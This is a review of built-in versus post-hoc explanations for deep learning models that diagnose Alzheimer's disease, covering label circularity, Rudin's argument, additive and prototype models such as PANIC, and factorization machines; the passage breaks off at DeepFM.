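# Built-in and post-hoc explanations for deep learning models that diagnose Alzheimer's disease

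## Alzheimer's diagnosis as a prediction problem

Alzheimer's disease is a progressive brain disease and the most common cause of dementia, a loss of memory and thinking severe enough to take away a person's independence. It accounts for roughly 60 to 70% of dementia cases, according to *Deep learning for Alzheimer's disease* (Shaikh, Jeyabose and Arjunan, 2025). Its hallmarks in brain tissue are plaques of the protein amyloid between nerve cells and tangles of the protein tau inside them. The brain also shrinks, and one of the first regions to do so is the hippocampus, which memory depends on. These changes can start up to two decades before anyone notices a symptom.

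Deep learning models, which are neural networks with many layers, can learn to diagnose Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, laboratory values and test scores. A model takes a set of measurements of one person, called features, and produces a probability for each possible diagnosis. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights until its outputs match, as closely as possible, the diagnoses that clinicians gave to people in a research cohort. The result is usually a black-box model, which is too complex for a person to follow from input to output. A doctor who reads "Alzheimer's dementia, 83%" cannot see why the model produced that result. Some researchers design models whose own terms give the reasons. Others keep the black box and explain it afterwards with a separate method, and a third group doubts that trust in a medical model should be based on explanations at all.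 Their disagreement depends on what the model predicts and which features it uses.

### Three labels and a forecast

Most studies sort people into three groups. Cognitively normal people perform about as well as expected for their age and education. People with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) have declined further than that, but not enough to significantly impair daily functioning (Tewari, Le and colleagues' 2025 review, *Explainable Graph Neural Networks*). People with Alzheimer's dementia have begun to lose their independence.

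Early Alzheimer's disease can cause MCI, but so can vascular damage, metabolic problems or depression. Its course also varies. *Longitudinal Patterns and Predictors of Cognitive Impairment Classification Stability* cites meta-analyses in which about 25 to 30% of people with MCI in community studies, and 8 to 14% in clinic-based studies, returned to normal. *Factors Predicting Reversion from Mild Cognitive Impairment to Normal Cognitive Functioning* reports that 10 to 15% of people with MCI in memory clinics progress to dementia each year, compared with 1 to 2% of older people in general.

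The boundary between MCI and dementia can also change with the diagnostic criteria. Criteria published in 2011 allowed people with MCI some mild difficulty in everyday activities. *Brief reviews* summarises work in which J. C. Morris applied this change to existing diagnoses at US Alzheimer's centres. Clinicians could have relabelled 99.8% of the people with very mild Alzheimer's dementia and 92.7% of those with mild dementia as having MCI. Some of a model's confusion between the two groups therefore comes from the labels, and a better architecture will not remove it.

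A related task is to predict which people with MCI will develop dementia. Researchers usually use later visits to divide them into progressive and stable groups. *Cerebrospinal fluid synaptosomal-associated protein 25 is a key player in synaptic degeneration* counted people as stable if they had not progressed during at least two years of follow-up, and excluded anyone who had returned to normal. Both choices are reasonable for a research study, but a "stable" person may progress in year three, and a doctor seeing new patients cannot exclude those who will later recover.

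### What goes into the model

Structural MRI shows the anatomy of the brain. Some models take the whole image as input, while others take measurements that software has extracted from it, such as the volume of the hippocampus or the thickness of the cortex in a given region. A suitable explanation is therefore a map of the brain for models that use images and a list of features for models that use measurements.

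Positron emission tomography (PET) follows a radioactive tracer through the brain. In FDG-PET the tracer behaves like glucose, so the scan shows where brain tissue uses less energy than it should. Other tracers bind to amyloid or tau and show where those proteins have built up. Doctors can also measure both proteins in spinal fluid drawn through a needle in the lower back.

The main genetic input to these models is APOE, a gene with a variant called e4. Shaikh and colleagues report that one copy of e4 roughly triples the usual risk of late-onset Alzheimer's and two copies raise it up to fifteen times, though many carriers never develop the disease. Dozens of other variants have small effects, and some models include them individually or as a combined risk score.

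Cognitive scores include the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) and the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR). The MMSE takes five to ten minutes and tests orientation, recall, attention, language and spatial skills, with a maximum of 30 points. The CDR runs from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe impairment). A clinician assigns it by interviewing the patient and someone who knows the patient well, and rating areas such as memory, judgment and personal care.

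### From symptoms to biology

The latest diagnostic criteria, published in *Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), define the disease by a biological process that begins before symptoms appear, not by the symptoms themselves. An abnormal result on certain biomarkers, which are measurable signs of that process, is enough for a diagnosis. The qualifying tests are amyloid PET, certain ratios of amyloid and tau in spinal fluid, and blood tests as accurate as the approved spinal-fluid tests.

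Several of the most common inputs to deep learning models are not on that list. Jack and colleagues class MRI and FDG-PET as markers of injury to nerve tissue, which also occurs in other brain diseases. They treat APOE e4 only as a risk factor, because a person can carry it without having Alzheimer's.

In one of their cases, an 89-year-old man had been clinically diagnosed with probable Alzheimer's several years earlier, and his MRI showed marked shrinkage of the hippocampus on both sides. His amyloid scan was abnormal, but his tau scan was unremarkable and could not account for the shrinkage or his symptoms. He probably had Alzheimer's together with a second disease, in which another protein damages much the same region. A model trained on brain volumes and clinical diagnoses could easily have attributed all of the shrinkage to Alzheimer's, and its diagnosis would have matched his doctors'.

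The criteria use a separate scale for symptoms. Clinical stage 3 corresponds roughly to MCI, and stages 4 to 6 to mild, moderate and severe dementia. Unlike the ordinary labels "MCI" and "dementia", the scale applies only to people whose biomarkers (or, in rare inherited cases, genes) show the disease.

Blood tests are making the biological measurements much easier to get. In May 2025, the US FDA cleared the first one, for people aged 55 and over with symptoms. It measures the ratio of one form of tau to one form of amyloid in blood plasma. In a study of 499 people with cognitive impairment, amyloid PET or spinal-fluid testing confirmed 91.7% of the positive results and 97.3% of the negative ones, while just under 20% of patients got an indeterminate result. The Alzheimer's Association (2025) welcomed a second test, cleared in October 2025, as the first that primary care doctors could use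 to rule out amyloid.

The FDA cleared two more blood tests in August 2026. PrecivityAD2 is the first for people as young as 40 (Alzheimer's Association, 2026), and it combines an amyloid ratio and a tau ratio into a single score, according to NeurologyLive's *FDA Clears PrecivityAD2 Alzheimer Blood Test for Symptomatic Patients 40 and Older* (2026). Elecsys pTau217 measures only one form of tau and can help rule amyloid in or out. In its statement on that test's clearance, the Alzheimer's Association (2026) repeated that no single test can diagnose the disease. All four tests detect amyloid pathology, but clinicians must still judge whether amyloid is causing a given patient's forgetfulness.

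### Who assigns the labels

The research data sets are older than these tests, and their labels are usually clinical. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), launched in 2003, follows volunteers with repeated scans, fluid samples and cognitive tests, and has enrolled roughly 2,000 people. Its current phase has about 65 sites in the United States and Canada and an age range of 55 to 90 (ADNI, 2023). The National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC) pools records from research centres across the United States and is far larger. *Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer's Disease* (Guillén and Frias-Martinez, 2026) uses NACC data from March 2025, when there were 53,318 participants. Guillén and Frias-Martinez caution that people who come to specialist research centres may not resemble patients elsewhere.

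In both collections, clinicians make the diagnosis using cognitive tests, as is ordinary medical practice. *The Alzheimer's Association clinical practice guideline* (Atri, 2024) describes the first step as combining a reliable history, from the patient and someone close to them, with the patient's performance on tests of memory, attention, language and other functions. ADNI has turned this practice into entry rules. *Surgery Is Not Associated With Early Presentation of Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2026 paper that used the ADNI cohort, lists the main cutoffs, and those for mild Alzheimer's match the protocol for ADNI's second phase.

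| Group at entry | MMSE | CDR |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitively normal | 24 to 30 | 0 |
| MCI | 24 to 30 | 0.5 |
| Mild Alzheimer's dementia | 20 to 26 | 0.5 or 1 |

Besides these two scores, ADNI's (2014) entry worksheet for MCI requires the volunteer to score below an education-adjusted cutoff when recalling a short story after a delay. The site physician must also judge that the volunteer's thinking and daily function are too well preserved for a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease.

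Still, try reading the table backwards. A CDR of 0 means cognitively normal, and a CDR of 1 means dementia. At a CDR of 0.5, an MMSE of 27 or more means MCI, and one below 24 means dementia. The only people left to work out are those with a CDR of 0.5 and an MMSE of 24, 25 or 26. (Sites could make exceptions for people with little schooling, and diagnoses at later visits need not follow the entry rules so strictly.)

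A model that receives these scores as inputs is therefore given part of the diagnosis it is meant to predict. Its accuracy will look excellent and its explanations will look sensible, with memory and judgment at the top, because the model has recovered the rule clinicians used to assign the labels. In the NACC models of Guillén and Frias-Martinez, for example, CDR items such as memory, orientation and judgment dominated the explanations. Some studies tie the labels even more closely to the scores. *Early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease using machine learning* kept ADNI participants only if they met MMSE and CDR thresholds as well as having the clinician's diagnosis. This makes labels consistent across ADNI's phases, but it also makes it more important to keep those scores out of the inputs.

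This circularity is less of a problem in forecasting, because today's MMSE score does not determine a diagnosis made three years from now, although clinicians will use the same kind of test to make it. Which inputs are circular also depends on how the label is defined. Jack and colleagues define the disease by amyloid and tau, so a model that predicts their label can fairly use cognitive scores as evidence, but amyloid and tau measurements would reveal the label.

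### Measuring a prediction

Many models compute their predictions as log-odds. If *p* is the probability of dementia, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% gives log-odds of 0, 80% gives about 1.39, and 20% gives about −1.39. Log-odds are convenient because a model can add up contributions of any size from many features, and the total always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. With three diagnoses, a model typically computes one score for each, and the difference between two scores is the log-odds of one diagnosis against the other.

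Plain accuracy, the share of people whom a model classifies correctly, is misleading when the groups differ in size. Among the records that Guillén and Frias-Martinez used for three-way diagnosis, 50.8% were normal, 18.4% MCI and 30.8% Alzheimer's. A program that classified everyone as normal would be right 50.8% of the time. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares classified correctly within each group, so the same program would score one third, the average of 100%, 0% and 0%. Random guessing among three classes would also score one third on average, so that is the baseline for any reported balanced accuracy in three-way diagnosis.

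For classification into two groups, studies often report the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient above a random control. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on ranking, a model with a high AUC can still produce probabilities that are far too confident.

### Effects, interactions and two kinds of explanation

Suppose a model uses only two features, whether a person carries APOE e4 and whether the hippocampus is small. In this invented example, a non-carrier with a hippocampus of normal size has log-odds of dementia of −2, a probability of about 12%. A small hippocampus adds 2 and e4 adds 1. These are main effects, since each depends on one feature alone. Together they would put a carrier with a small hippocampus at +1, or 73%, but suppose the model's output is +2, or 88%. The extra 1 is an interaction, an effect that appears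 only when both features are present. Clinically, it would mean that a small hippocampus is a stronger sign of dementia in carriers than in other people. An explanation with one number per feature must either divide the extra 1 between the two features or leave it out.

A model is interpretable by design if a person can read its terms as the reasons for its prediction. In the toy model, the starting value of −2 and the contributions of 2, 1 and 1 are both the calculation and the explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, such as changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. Post-hoc methods let the designer use any architecture, but they raise the question of faithfulness, which is whether the explanation matches what the model computes. Built-in explanations largely avoid that question as long as the terms are few enough to read,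 but they limit the form of the model. Neither approach guarantees that the model is right about the disease.

Either kind of explanation can be local or global. A local explanation accounts for one patient's prediction: this woman's small hippocampus added 2, her e4 added 1, and the combination added 1 more. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all patients, for example by ranking features by their average influence. If few people in a cohort carry e4, it may rank low in the global explanation but still change the diagnosis for a carrier.

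## The case for building the explanation into the model

Several designers of interpretable networks for Alzheimer's disease cite *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) as their reason for building them. In it, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that when a prediction can change someone's life, the model should be one that people can understand directly. Many of her examples came from criminal justice, but she meant the argument to apply to medicine too.

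### Why an added explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that reproduces most of the behaviour of a black box. If the second model matched the black box on every input, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that cannot replace the black box must therefore differ from it on some inputs, and a user does not know which. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. A tenth of the explanations are then wrong, and she concludes that the user can trust neither the explanations nor the black box.

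A post-hoc explanation can match a model's outputs perfectly and still name the wrong features, because two models can produce the same outputs from different features. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so the linear model could have used race to reproduce scores that COMPAS had calculated without it. The same mistake could occur with brain measurements. The brain's fluid-filled ventricles tend to widen as the hippocampus shrinks, so an explanation could credit the ventricles with predictions that the model based on the hippocampus.

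Her separate objection to heatmaps is that they show which parts of an image influenced the network, but not how the network used them. For one photograph of a dog, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same. A heatmap is not meant to reproduce the model's outputs, so the proof that explanations must be wrong does not strictly apply to it. It is still incomplete, and how much that matters depends on what the doctor wants to know.

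Rudin also gives practical reasons. Doctors and judges often know something that is not in the database, and with a black box they cannot tell whether the model has already accounted for it. Complicated models also make data-entry errors more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 items, so if people enter 1% of them wrongly, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. And when a black box paired with an explanation model fails, its owner has to debug both.

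### Accuracy, and the conditions she sets

These arguments would not persuade a hospital if interpretable models missed more cases of disease. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, particularly when the data consist of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, she and her colleagues found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed data set. They gained much more by examining the results and correcting the errors they found in the data. She also reports that three if-then rules, using only age, sex and the number of past offences, predict re-arrest about as well as COMPAS.

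Rudin bases her theoretical argument on what she calls the Rashomon set, all the models that fit a given data set about equally well. Because data are finite, this set is often large, and a large and varied set probably contains a simple model. That is a reason to expect accurate interpretable models to exist, but finding one can be a hard computing problem. The variety is also a problem for medicine, because these models can produce different reasons for the same diagnosis, and a readable model can still be wrong about the disease. Rudin sees the variety mainly as an advantage, because experts can choose the model they find easiest to understand.

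Her position is milder than her title suggests. She limits it to high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting, and she accepts black boxes in research as a way to find out what accuracy is possible. She says each field must define interpretability for itself. For tabular data, it often means using few terms, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. She admits interpretable models take more computing and expert time, but thinks high-stakes decisions justify both.

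Rudin suggests that regulators could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone selling a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Either rule would allow a black box that diagnosed Alzheimer's better than interpretable models do.

### Additive models

The simplest model to read is linear. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

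*score* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

In a linear model, losing a cubic centimetre of hippocampus always changes the score by the same amount, whether the hippocampus was large or already badly shrunken. A generalized additive model (GAM) removes this restriction by replacing each weight with a curve:

*score* = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …

The curve for hippocampal volume can be flat across the normal range and rise steeply as volume falls below it. Because the curve depends on only one feature, a person can plot it and see that feature's whole main effect.

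In an invented example, a GAM's score is the log-odds of dementia and starts at −1.0. One patient's small hippocampus adds 1.6, her high tau adds 0.9, and her long education subtracts 0.3. The total is 1.2, a probability of 77%. If her hippocampus had contributed nothing, the total would have been −0.4, or 40%. A doctor who suspects that a second disease shrank her hippocampus, as in the case of the 89-year-old man with an unremarkable tau scan, can see at once how much the diagnosis depends on it.

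Newer additive models use machine learning to find the curves. *dnamite* (2025), which introduces a software package for these models, reports that they compare well with the best black-box models on tabular data. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds each curve from many small decision trees. The algorithm cycles through the features, and each new tree uses one feature to correct a little of the remaining error. After many rounds, the trees for each feature add up to its curve, which looks like a staircase.

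An EBM can also include pairs of features. After fitting a curve for each feature, the algorithm estimates how much of the remaining error each pair could remove and keeps the most useful pairs. Each pair adds a term *f*₁₂(*x*₁, *x*₂), which a person can view as a coloured grid. This selection is necessary because 41 features, for example, form 820 pairs, far too many to inspect. A factorization machine keeps every pair but restricts the form of the weights. EBMs cannot learn features from images, so *GL-ICNN* (Kang, Jiskoot and colleagues, 2025) combines an EBM with a convolutional neural network, the usual type of network for images.

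A neural additive model has one small neural network for each feature. Each network takes in one number and puts out one number, so a plot of output against input describes its behaviour completely, even though the network is as opaque inside as any other.

The separate terms can still mislead if they cancel each other out. One network could add 1 to every patient's score while another subtracted 1, and a reader would see two strong effects where there were none. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) discouraged this in *DeepGAM* by penalising large outputs and limiting each output to between −1 and 1. They trained their model to detect depression in 1,024 people with heart disease. Five features worked about as well as all 99, although the model's AUC was only 0.600.

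### PANIC: adding a brain scan to the sum

A scan has hundreds of thousands of voxels (three-dimensional pixels), and a separate curve for each would be useless. Wolf, Pölsterl and Wachinger (2023), in *Don't PANIC*, found another way to put a scan into an additive model. Their network, PANIC, calculates a score for each of three diagnoses (normal, MCI and dementia):

*score* = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*₄₁(*x*₄₁) + *g*₁(*scan*) + *g*₂(*scan*)

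Every term has a separate value for each diagnosis. To get probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all three results.

The 41 tabular features are age, sex, education, three spinal-fluid measurements of amyloid and tau, the volumes of the left and right hippocampus, the thickness of the left and right entorhinal cortex (a neighbouring region that also shrinks early), and 31 genetic variants. Each continuous feature has its own small neural network, while sex and the genetic variants have simple weights. Wolf and colleagues left out MMSE and CDR scores, so PANIC cannot simply recover the rule that clinicians used to assign the labels.

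When a value is missing, PANIC replaces that feature's function with a learned constant, which differs for each diagnosis. The missing measurement doesn't have to be estimated, and a reader can see what its absence contributed. But a missing test can then count as evidence. If people with dementia skipped the spinal tap more often than others, PANIC could learn to treat a skipped tap as a sign of dementia.

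The terms *g*₁ and *g*₂ compare the patient's FDG-PET scan with prototypes, which are stored patterns from the scans of earlier patients. Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues had developed prototype networks on photographs of birds. Their network identifies a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training photographs. Each prototype covers one small patch, so no single prototype could represent shrinkage of the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. PANIC therefore uses a later design, XProtoNet, in which a prototype can cover several separate regions.

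The comparison has four steps:

1. A convolutional network turns the scan into a coarse three-dimensional grid, with 64 numbers at each position.
2. Another part of the network produces an attention map for each prototype, with a value between 0 and 1 at each position.
3. The model multiplies the grid by the map and averages over all positions, which leaves a single list of 64 numbers.
4. It calculates the cosine similarity between this list and the prototype's own 64 numbers. The similarity is 1 if the two lists are proportional, and the model adds it directly to the score.

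Each diagnosis has two prototypes. During training, the algorithm repeatedly replaces each prototype with the closest list from a real training scan with the same diagnosis, so a doctor can look at the scan each prototype came from.

Training minimises the classification error plus five penalties. One keeps the outputs for the tabular features small, for much the same reason as in DeepGAM. Two others shape the prototypes so that a scan closely matches at least one from its own diagnosis and none from the others. The last two apply to the attention maps, which should cover as little of the brain as possible and should rotate or resize with the scan.

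Wolf and colleagues trained PANIC on the first visits of 1,245 ADNI participants, of whom 379 were normal, 610 had MCI and 256 had dementia. They divided the participants into five groups and tested on each in turn. PANIC's balanced accuracy was 60.7%, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 56.2% for DAFT, a black-box model by the same three researchers that also combines scans with tabular data.

The standard deviation across folds was 4.4 points for PANIC and 4.5 for DAFT, about as large as the difference between the two models' scores. With only five folds and one competing model, the result is decent evidence that PANIC's additive design did not hurt its performance, but only weak evidence that PANIC was better. Wolf and colleagues conclude that interpretability "does not necessitate a loss in prediction performance", which is about as much as these results can support. Both models were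 also wrong often enough that it is worth asking how they reached a given diagnosis.

### Errors that readers could see

Most of PANIC's curves matched what was already known. A smaller left hippocampus raised the predicted odds of dementia, as did more tau or less amyloid in the spinal fluid. (Amyloid falls in the fluid as it builds up in the brain.) A variant in the APOE gene mattered little to the score for "normal" but a lot to the score for dementia.

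Other curves looked wrong. The MCI curve for the right hippocampus had an odd shape at very low volumes, where the model seemed to have fitted a few unusual people. The age curve had a similar problem around 60, because few participants were that young. The model also linked the genetic variant rs28834970 to lower odds of dementia, although a study of 74,046 people had linked it to higher risk.

Wolf and colleagues also describe what would happen if someone typed a 71-year-old patient's age as 30. The contribution of age to the dementia score would jump from −0.138 to 3.28. If the other two scores stayed the same, this would multiply the odds of dementia by about 30. The contribution of age would be the largest number in this patient's explanation, which would make the error easier to notice there than in the model's accuracy on the whole test set, which would not reveal it.

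This advantage has a limit. Readers recognised rs28834970 as a mistake because an earlier study had found the opposite. The variant with the most influence overall was rs62097986, which researchers suspect affects brain volume early in development. Wolf and colleagues did not question that result, though it came from the same model and the same 1,245 people. If nobody knows the right answer, readers cannot tell from a plot of the model whether a result is a discovery or a fluke. An unexpected sign is also not always an error, because a feature known as a suppressor variable can help a model by cancelling noise in another feature.

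PANIC is also a lot to read. With 41 tabular features and three diagnoses, it has 123 functions and six prototypes, far more than the seven or so items that Rudin thinks people can handle. A doctor can look at the biggest contributions for one patient and skip the rest, but anyone checking the whole model has to go through every function and prototype.

### Is a prototype as readable as a curve?

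A curve shows the direction and size of an effect at every value of a feature, but PANIC's explanation of a scan contains less information. For one correctly diagnosed patient with dementia, it consisted of a similarity of 0.44 to one prototype, a smaller contribution from a second, and attention maps of the regions involved. Like the heatmaps Rudin criticizes, this explanation shows where the scan resembles an earlier patient's scan, but not whether the resemblance lies in low glucose use, the shape of the ventricles or something about the scanner.

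The maps were hard to interpret. The two dementia prototypes covered areas around the ventricles and parts of the parietal lobe, which earlier research had linked to Alzheimer's. They also covered much of the occipital lobe at the back of the brain, and one covered the cerebellum. Alzheimer's usually affects both regions late and relatively little, and Wolf and colleagues did not explain why they should matter. A curve would at least have shown whether higher or lower activity in those regions counted as evidence of disease.

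Wolf and colleagues found that FDG-PET was the most important input overall, but their ranking may overstate the scan's influence. They ranked inputs by the average size of their contributions to the scores. The 64 numbers in each list cannot be negative, so neither can a similarity, and every scan adds something to all three scores. Any amount it adds equally to all three counts towards the ranking but cancels out when the model calculates probabilities.

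A more basic problem is that the maps can point to the wrong place. *Keep the Faith* (Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues, 2023), whose authors include all three of PANIC's designers, proved this for ProtoPNet, the original prototype network. Its example is an image of three by three pixels in which only the top-left pixel is bright. Two small convolutional layers shift the signal down and to the right, producing a two-by-two grid in which only the bottom-right cell is active. When ProtoPNet enlarges that grid and lays it over the image, the bottom-right corner lights up, even though only the top-left pixel had any effect. In a deep network, a single cell can depend on the entire image, so its position does not reliably show where the evidence came from.

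In *SIC*, Wolf, Kavak and colleagues (2025) wrote that the same problem extends to XProtoNet, the design that PANIC uses. During training, PANIC penalizes maps that fail to rotate with the scan. This should discourage the worst errors, since a network that always shifted the signal in one direction would be penalized, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained network will avoid them.

The two papers offer different remedies. *Keep the Faith* leaves the prototype network mostly unchanged and uses Shapley values to calculate how much each pixel contributed to each similarity. Shapley values average a pixel's effect over all the orders in which pixels could be revealed. On birds, dogs and chest X-rays, the resulting maps scored more than a thousand times better than ProtoPNet's own in a test that altered the supposedly important pixels and measured the change in output. However, Shapley values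 are a post-hoc method, so the part of the model that was meant to provide a built-in explanation now needs a separate method to explain it.

SIC changes the network instead. For each image, the network's layers combine into one table of weights, so each pixel's contribution follows directly from the calculation. The group tested SIC on everyday photographs and chest X-rays, but not on dementia scans.

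The case for PANIC is stronger for its tabular features than for its scans. The sum is exact in both cases, because the similarities are the numbers that the model adds up. But a deep network computes each similarity, and a person cannot check it as they can check the curve for a tabular feature.

### Designs from 2025 and 2026

Newer dementia models build in interpretability to very different degrees. The closest to a plain additive model is the one in *Neural Additive Deep Clustering Survival Machines* (Noshin, Hou and colleagues, 2025), which uses amyloid PET scans from ADNI to predict how soon people will progress. Its small networks produce a curve for each brain region that shows how amyloid there relates to progression. The model's C-index, the chance that it gives the higher risk to whichever of two people progresses first, was 0.777, compared with 0.779 and 0.778 for two black boxes.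 The standard deviations were 0.02 to 0.03, so the three performed about equally well. One of the six most influential regions was in the cerebellum, which again raises the question of whether a readable curve reflects a real relationship or chance.

*LearnAD* (Andrews, Ahmadi-Abhari and colleagues, 2026) uses if-then rules in place of curves. It measures the strength of the connections between 84 brain regions in 304 ADNI participants, half with Alzheimer's and half without. In the best version, a decision tree picks the three most useful connections. A second program then looks for rules about them, minimising the length of the rules plus a penalty for each person they misclassify. This is very close to the objective that Rudin proposed for logical models, which adds the error rate to a penalty for every extra term.

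The rules contained about 23 conditions and facts, compared with 251 for an ordinary decision tree and 797 for a random forest, which combines many trees. Rules about the connection between the left hippocampus and the left temporal pole, at the front of the temporal lobe, appeared in every run. The rules were 65.7% accurate, compared with 58.6% for the decision tree, 68.9% for a graph neural network and 69.9% for the random forest. In another version, where the rules and a random forest used the same six connections, the rules scored 65.7% and the forest scored 70.7%. That five-point gap is a fair estimate of how much accuracy is lost by using short rules on these data, a loss Andrews and colleagues consider reasonable.

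Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed *CERD* to handle missing data, because nearly 30% of the measurements they wanted from ADNI were absent. CERD estimates the missing information from the person's other results, whereas PANIC uses the same constant for everyone who lacks a given test. CERD also labels each type of data as observed or generated. Separate branches of the network then make predictions from each type of data, each pair of types and all of them together. The final probability is a weighted sum of their predictions, in which generated data can receive less weight. The model was more accurate than six competitors on ADNI and on a study of adolescent brain development.

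CERD divides each probability exactly among the types of data, but it mixes information between the types before they reach their separate branches. The branch labelled "MRI" may therefore contain information from genetics, so a 30% contribution from MRI does not mean that the scan alone supplied it. PANIC avoids this problem because it mixes nothing before adding the contributions. To check CERD's ranking of the data types, Wan and colleagues compared it with Shapley-based rankings from separately trained classifiers, and the rankings largely agreed.

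*Self-Supervised Cross-Encoder for Neurodegenerative Disease Diagnosis* (Cheng, Zhao and Yang, 2025) constrains the features its model uses but does not express them in readable terms. The network takes two MRI scans of the same person from different visits and encodes each as two sets of numbers, one for what stays the same and one for what changes. The split is enforced by requiring the network to reconstruct both scans after the "same" sets are swapped between visits. The diagnosis uses only the "changing" set, and a penalty makes that set depend on as few voxels as possible.

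Balanced accuracy was 84.8% for telling Alzheimer's from normal and 72.5% for telling progressive from stable MCI. Without the voxel penalty, accuracy on the first task fell to 81.6%, so a constraint meant to help interpretation seems to have improved accuracy too, although each test set had only 47 people. But to show what the network had learned, Cheng and colleagues used Grad-CAM, a post-hoc heatmap method. The resulting heatmaps highlighted the hippocampus and temporal lobe more compactly than those of competing networks. The constraint may well have produced a simpler model, but readers still need a separate method to see what it learned.

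The model in *AD-Reasoning* (2026) combines MRI with clinical information and writes out its reasons along with the diagnosis. Training rewards reasons that follow published diagnostic guidelines and agree with the diagnosis. Doctors would probably find this kind of explanation the easiest to read. But the diagnosis is not calculated by adding up the written reasons, so a model can write reasons that fit both the guidelines and the diagnosis even if the diagnosis came from something else in the scan.

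## A factorization machine combined with a deep network

PANIC has no term for the combined effect of a small hippocampus and APOE e4, and an EBM has interaction terms for only a few chosen pairs of features, whereas a factorization machine has one for every pair. Two years before PANIC, two of its designers, Sebastian Pölsterl and Christian Wachinger, helped build a model for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease that combined a factorization machine with a deep network. The group wanted the factorization machine to provide interactions that people could read and the deep network to provide accuracy.

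### A weight for every pair

Rendle (2010), in *Factorization Machines*, introduced the model for data in which most values are zero, such as records of which users rated which films. Its score is

*score* = *w*₀ + Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ (*v*ᵢ·*v*ⱼ)*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ

The first sum is an ordinary linear model. The second covers every pair of different features once. A factorization machine learns a vector *v*ᵢ, a short list of *k* numbers, for each feature, and the weight for a pair is the inner product of its two vectors, which is the sum of their position-by-position products. A linear model with interactions would normally learn a separate weight for each pair.

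A model with *n* features has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features, but one vector of length *k* per feature takes only *nk* numbers. The Alzheimer's model has 109 features and therefore 5,886 pairs. Vectors of length ten would produce the weights for all of these pairs from 1,090 numbers. The vectors reduce the count only when there are many features. With three features and vectors of length two, the model needs six numbers to produce three weights.

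Sharing also lets the model estimate interactions for pairs that never appear in the training data. In Rendle's example, a user, Alice, has never rated *Star Trek*, so a separate weight for that pair would stay at zero. But she has rated *Star Wars*, and the ratings of another user, Bob, suggest that the two films appeal to people in similar ways. Training therefore gives the films similar vectors, and the model predicts an interaction between Alice and *Star Trek* close to the one between Alice and *Star Wars*.

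A factorization machine can produce a weight for two rare genetic variants even if nobody in the cohort carries both, by inferring it from other pairs. Inferring weights this way is useful for recommending films, but it needs care in medicine because a reader who sees only the number cannot tell that it was inferred.

Long enough vectors can reproduce any set of pair weights. Rendle recommends short vectors for sparse data because such data contain too little information to estimate complicated interactions. Short vectors restrict the model and may improve its predictions for new cases.

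### The shortcut

Calculating every pair separately is slow when there are many features, and Rendle found a way to avoid it. For example, an invented patient has three features. Her hippocampal volume is 1.5 standard deviations below average (*x*₁ = −1.5), she carries APOE e4 (*x*₂ = 1), and her tau is abnormal (*x*₃ = 1). Their vectors are *v*₁ = (0.6, −0.2), *v*₂ = (−0.5, 0.4) and *v*₃ = (0.3, 0.5).

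| Pair | Weight (inner product) | Product of the values | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume and e4 | −0.38 | −1.5 | 0.57 |
| Volume and tau | 0.08 | −1.5 | −0.12 |
| e4 and tau | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.50 |

The weight for the pair of hippocampal volume and e4 is negative. The patient's value for volume is also negative, so the pair raises her score. The same weight would lower the score of a carrier with an unusually large hippocampus.

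The shortcut comes from the rule for squaring a sum:

(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃)² = *a*₁² + *a*₂² + *a*₃² + 2(*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₁*a*₃ + *a*₂*a*₃)

The last bracket contains every pair once, so it equals half of what remains after subtracting the separate squares from the square of the sum. A factorization machine applies this to one position in the vectors at a time, where each *a* is the number in that position multiplied by the feature's value.

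In the first position, the three products are −0.9, −0.5 and 0.3. Their sum is −1.1, which squares to 1.21, and their squares add up to 1.15. Half the difference is 0.03. In the second position, the products are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Their sum is 1.2, which squares to 1.44, and their squares add up to 0.50. Half the difference is 0.47. The two positions together give 0.50, as before.

The model goes through the *n* features once for each of the *k* positions instead of calculating every pair, so the work grows in proportion to *nk* rather than *n*²*k*.

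### DeepFM

Rendle's model can include interactions among three or more features, but people usually stop at pairs because larger interactions take more computation. In *DeepFM*, Guo, Tang and colleagues (2017) added a deep network to learn these larger interactions. They wanted to predict whether someone would click on an advertisement or download an app. In one app store, they noticed that people often downloaded food-delivery apps at mealtimes, which is an interaction between two features, the type of app and the time of day. They also noticed that male teenagers liked shooting games, which is an interaction among three features, the type of app and the user's age and sex.

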